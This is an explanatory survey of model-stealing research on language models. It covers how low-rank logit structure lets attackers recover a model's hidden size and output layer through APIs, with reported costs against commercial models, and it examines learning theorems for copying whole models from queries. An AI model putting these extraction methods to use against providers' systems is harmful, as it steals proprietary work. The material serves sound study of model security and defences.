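The attacks that recover a ReLU network's weights exactly don't work on large language models, for several reasons given in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). The input is text, so an attacker can't change it by tiny amounts. The networks contain components those attacks can't handle, such as attention, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted that way. Their outputs also have limited precision. Theorists have instead used linear relations among a language model's outputs, which hold exactly for the model's final layer and approximately for whole continuations of a prompt.

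### Why next-token scores have low rank

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. From the prompt, the network computes a hidden vector g of h numbers. It multiplies g by an output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get one logit per token:

z = Wg.

The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. The hidden vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Each list of 32,000 scores is a linear combination of the 4,096 columns of W, so all the lists lie in a subspace with at most 4,096 dimensions.

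The table gives the output matrix of a toy model with five tokens and a hidden size of two, along with the model's scores for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, g = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, g = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, g = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | −4 |

An attacker sees only the scores. The third list equals the second minus the first, and the scores for any further prompt are also a linear combination of the first two lists. So the matrix of collected scores has rank 2 no matter how many prompts the attacker adds, even though a matrix with five tokens could have rank 5. This rank equals the hidden size, provided that neither the hidden vectors nor the columns of W lie in a smaller subspace.

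The singular values of a score matrix measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. In practice, rounding makes all of them nonzero, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the values.

Services usually return probabilities instead of logits, but this hides little. The softmax function shifts all the logits for a prompt by the same amount before exponentiating them, so subtracting the mean from the log-probabilities removes the shift. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) showed that the probabilities have the same low-dimensional structure as the logits, and that once an attacker knows the subspace, a few scores determine the rest. In the toy model, for example, the score of C is always the sum of the scores of A and B.

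### Recovering the output layer

The collected scores also give the output matrix itself, up to a change of coordinates. Placing the toy model's first two lists of scores side by side gives a 5 × 2 matrix equal to WG, where the columns of G are the unknown hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). For any invertible G,

(WG)(G⁻¹g) = Wg,

so a model with the output matrix WG and correspondingly altered hidden vectors gives exactly the same answers. Carlini and colleagues proved that an attacker can recover W up to such a matrix, and that no attacker can recover W itself from the logits of a standard transformer.

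The ambiguity shrinks if the network rescales every hidden vector to the same length just before the output layer, as modern transformers do. The hidden vectors then lie on a sphere, and the scores on an ellipsoid. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains that fitting the ellipsoid determines W up to a rotation or reflection, which cannot be determined from the scores. Khilar demonstrated this on a toy model with h = 64, whose ellipsoid has 2,080 unknown coefficients. With h = 4,096 there would be about 8.4 million, and each list of scores supplies only one equation. Carlini and colleagues had described the idea but had an efficient algorithm only for the weaker form of recovery.

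Carlini and colleagues tested their attack on six open models and found the hidden size of five to within one. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. With the best choice of G, the typical error in an entry of W was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked commercial models, with OpenAI's approval. For under $20, they recovered the output matrices of two older models, ada and babbage, and confirmed hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. They recovered only the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering its whole output matrix would cost less than $2,000. Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated that model's hidden size at about 4,096. Carlini's team reports that OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack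 harder or more expensive.

Finlayson and colleagues saw no obvious fix that would keep both the architecture and the usefulness of the interface. They argued that providers might prefer to leave the structure visible, because the subspace identifies a model and lets customers detect unannounced updates. Adding noise to the scores would protect the matrix better than the hidden size. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the estimate of the hidden size was still correct when the noise was as large as the scores.

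The output matrix is a small part of a language model. In LLaMA 7B, it has about 131 million entries, or roughly 2% of the weights. Khilar argues that most weights in the layer below can't be recovered, because the inputs that reach that layer may occupy only a few directions. In one toy network, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a matrix had no effect on any output. The example doesn't show how much of a real transformer is unrecoverable for this reason, and Khilar leaves a general theorem as an open problem. The example also doesn't rule out a functionally equivalent copy, which needn't match weights that never affect the output.

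### Treating the model as a distribution over texts

Other theoretical work studies whether an attacker can reproduce a model's behaviour, regardless of its weights. It treats a language model as a probability distribution over texts of T tokens. Success is usually measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the victim and the copy assign to the same set of texts. If the distance is 0.01, the probability that an output has any given property differs by at most one percentage point between the two models.

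Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, assume that the model's distribution over texts has low rank. For each t, the probabilities of each future (the remaining tokens) given each history (the first t tokens) form a matrix. The distribution has rank S if this matrix has rank at most S for every t. An example is a hidden Markov model, an early kind of language model that moves at random among S hidden states and emits a token at each step. The history affects the future only through the probabilities of the S states, so the rank is at most S.

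Liu and Moitra studied an attacker who can submit any history and receives a random continuation, but no probabilities. They proved that this attacker can learn any distribution of rank S to within a chosen total variation distance. The number of queries and the computing time are polynomial in S, the sequence length T, the vocabulary size and the inverse of the permitted error.

Their algorithm stores a small set of reference histories for each length, chosen so that the distribution of futures after any other history is approximately a combination of the distributions after the reference histories. To generate text, the copy keeps track of the coefficients of this combination and updates them after each token. Small errors in the updates could grow exponentially with the length of the text. The copy prevents this by solving an optimisation problem at every step, which replaces the updated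 combination with the closest one that has suitably small coefficients.

The theorem needs only sampled text, but modern language models don't satisfy its assumption. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) note in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that these models produce almost entirely different futures from different histories. The columns for those histories hardly overlap, so none is close to a combination of the others.

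Suppose a model writes 20 random bits and then repeats them, copying each one correctly with probability 0.9. Each of the 2²⁰ possible first halves leads to a different distribution over second halves, and these distributions are linearly independent, so the rank is 1,048,576. In terms of logits, though, the model is simple. When it repeats a bit, the log-probability of "1", minus the average log-probability of the two tokens, is about +1.1 if the original bit was 1 and −1.1 if it was 0. Twenty numbers are therefore enough to determine the distribution over second halves.

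### Low logit rank

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gives a second definition of rank, based on this kind of simplicity. Its logit matrix has a row for each history h and a column for each pair of a future f and a next token z. Each entry is the mean-centred log-probability of z after h followed by f. A model has logit rank d if every such matrix has rank at most d. The 20-bit model has logit rank 20.

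The output layer alone doesn't guarantee that the whole matrix has low rank. It limits the rank of the columns for any single future to the hidden size, but different futures could depend on different features of the history, so the rank of the whole matrix could grow with the number of futures.

Golowich and colleagues proved that a language model has low logit rank exactly when it can be described by a simple mechanism. The mechanism keeps a state of d numbers, computes logits by multiplying the state by a matrix, and after each token updates the state by multiplying it by another matrix that depends on the token and its position. Every step except the softmax is linear.

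To see whether real models come close, they computed logit matrices for small OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba models, using up to 10,000 histories and futures from sources such as Wikipedia. The i-th singular value fell roughly like i^(−α), with α = 0.536 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. When α is above ½, for any chosen relative error, some fixed rank is enough however large the matrix is, while below ½ a small enough error requires a rank that grows in proportion to the matrix's size. An untrained OLMo model had an α of about 0.374, so the structure comes from training.

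However, α is only slightly above ½. For large matrices, the relative error of a rank-r approximation falls like r^(½ − α), which is r^(−0.036) here. At that rate, halving the error would take about 230 million times the rank. The later paper measured the average absolute error for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. That error fell somewhat faster with the rank d, roughly like d^(−0.1), but halving it would still take 1,024 times the rank.

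Even a rough approximation captures real relations between prompts. Golowich and colleagues expressed a target prompt as a combination of nonsense prompts made of shuffled tokens. They then generated a continuation by appending the text generated so far to each nonsense prompt and combining the model's logits. The resulting predictions were closer to the model's own predictions from the target prompt than those of an earlier training checkpoint were. However, to find the combination, they had to query the model on the target prompt followed by nonsense text.

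### A learning guarantee and its price

The learning theorem for low logit rank assumes that the attacker can submit any text and receive the log-probability of every possible next token. Liu and Moitra's attacker receives less information, and none of the production interfaces that Carlini and colleagues knew of in 2024 returned this much directly.

The algorithm again uses reference histories but compares them on a limited set of test futures. It repeatedly checks whether the current combinations also predict the victim's logits on newly sampled text. If a check fails, the algorithm adds the text that exposed the error to the test futures. The process ends because, in a space of d dimensions, failures can reveal new directions only about d times for each text position, ignoring logarithmic factors.

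The first paper gave a polynomial guarantee for models whose logit rank is exactly d. The second extended it to models whose logits are only close to rank d on average, for histories and futures drawn from the model's own text. The extension works because the algorithm's queries, apart from a few arbitrary tokens, are pieces of ordinary samples joined together. An algorithm that queried very unlikely texts could get logits far from the low-rank approximation.

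For a vocabulary of V tokens and a total variation distance of ε, the number of queries is of order

T¹³·d⁴·V⁴/ε⁴,

ignoring logarithmic factors. With texts of 100 tokens, rank 1,000, a vocabulary of 50,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 6 × 10⁶⁰. The victim's average distance from rank d must also be below roughly

ε⁹ / (T³¹·d^9.5·V⁴),

or about 10⁻¹¹⁸ in this example. A higher rank doesn't help, because the permitted error shrinks like d^(−9.5) while the measured error shrinks only like d^(−0.1).

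Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the difference in exponents, but believe theirs is the first end-to-end guarantee for a plausible model of modern language models. The measurements support the kind of structure they assume, but none comes near the accuracy the theorem requires. They say that the dependence on text length and vocabulary can't be removed entirely, and leave open whether the dependence on rank can. The formulas describe what their proof needs, so a practical attack might succeed with far fewer queries. A simplified version of the algorithm learned a rank-4,000 copy of TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. The copy wrote readable but odd sentences.

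### What is proved about copying from sampled text

Laboratories that train on the answers of a competitor's model usually collect its text and train a transformer to predict it. The theorems above concern different algorithms, and most of them also assume better access to the model than these laboratories have.

Attackers are worst off when they receive random texts and cannot choose any prompts. Learning can then be intractable even at logit rank 2, if learning parity with noise is as hard as cryptographers believe. For example, suppose a victim model writes 128 random bits and then a final bit that indicates, with a 10% error rate, whether a secret subset of the 128 contains an odd number of ones. The model only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so its logit rank is tiny. But an attacker who sees only random texts has to solve the noisy parity problem to predict the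 final bit.

An attacker who can choose the prompts can easily copy this victim model. The attacker submits a 128-bit prompt containing a single 1 and samples the final bit a few dozen times. The majority answer shows whether that position belongs to the secret subset, and 128 such prompts reveal the whole subset. The hardness result therefore has little bearing on attackers who write their own prompts. It is also a worst-case result for low-rank models, whereas companies successfully train real language models on samples of text.

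An intermediate case is an attacker who chooses prompts but receives only sampled tokens. Liu and Moitra's theorem covers this attacker for distributions of low probability rank, but Golowich and colleagues list the question as open for low logit rank. The attacker could estimate each log-probability by sampling repeatedly, but if the centred logits range between −λ and λ, the number of samples needed grows like e^(2λ). With λ = 10, that factor is about 485 million, before multiplying by the vocabulary size. If the service lets customers flatten the distribution enough by raising the temperature setting, the number of samples needed becomes polynomial.

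Rare tokens matter because the learning algorithm combines logits. Suppose a victim model with two tokens has logits (40, 0) after one history and (40, 20) after another. The second token's probabilities are about e^(−40) and e^(−20), so samples would almost never distinguish the two histories. But if the algorithm multiplies both lists of logits by 1/40, they become (1, 0) and (1, ½), and the second token's probabilities become 27% and 38%, so the difference now affects the copy's predictions.

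A lemma by Golowich and colleagues applies to any copy, including an ordinary surrogate trained on text. Suppose that, on prefixes of the victim's own texts, the average total variation distance between the copy's and the victim's next-token distributions is εₜ at position t. The distance between their distributions over whole texts is then at most the sum of the εₜ. For texts of 500 tokens, an average distance of 0.001 per token guarantees a distance of at most 0.5. The lemma does not bound how much text the surrogate needs to reach a given error.

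None of these theorems gives that number for a transformer trained by gradient descent. The one-step theorem behind subliminal learning covers gradient descent on a teacher's outputs, but it requires the student and teacher to share initial weights, and it doesn't give the number either. The learning theorems also assume an attacker who knows nothing about language, whereas a competing laboratory starts with its own capable model.

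Total variation distance is also closer to fidelity than to task accuracy, and task accuracy probably matters more to such a laboratory. A surrogate that solves every programming problem the victim can solve but always formats its code differently could have a distance close to 1 from the victim.
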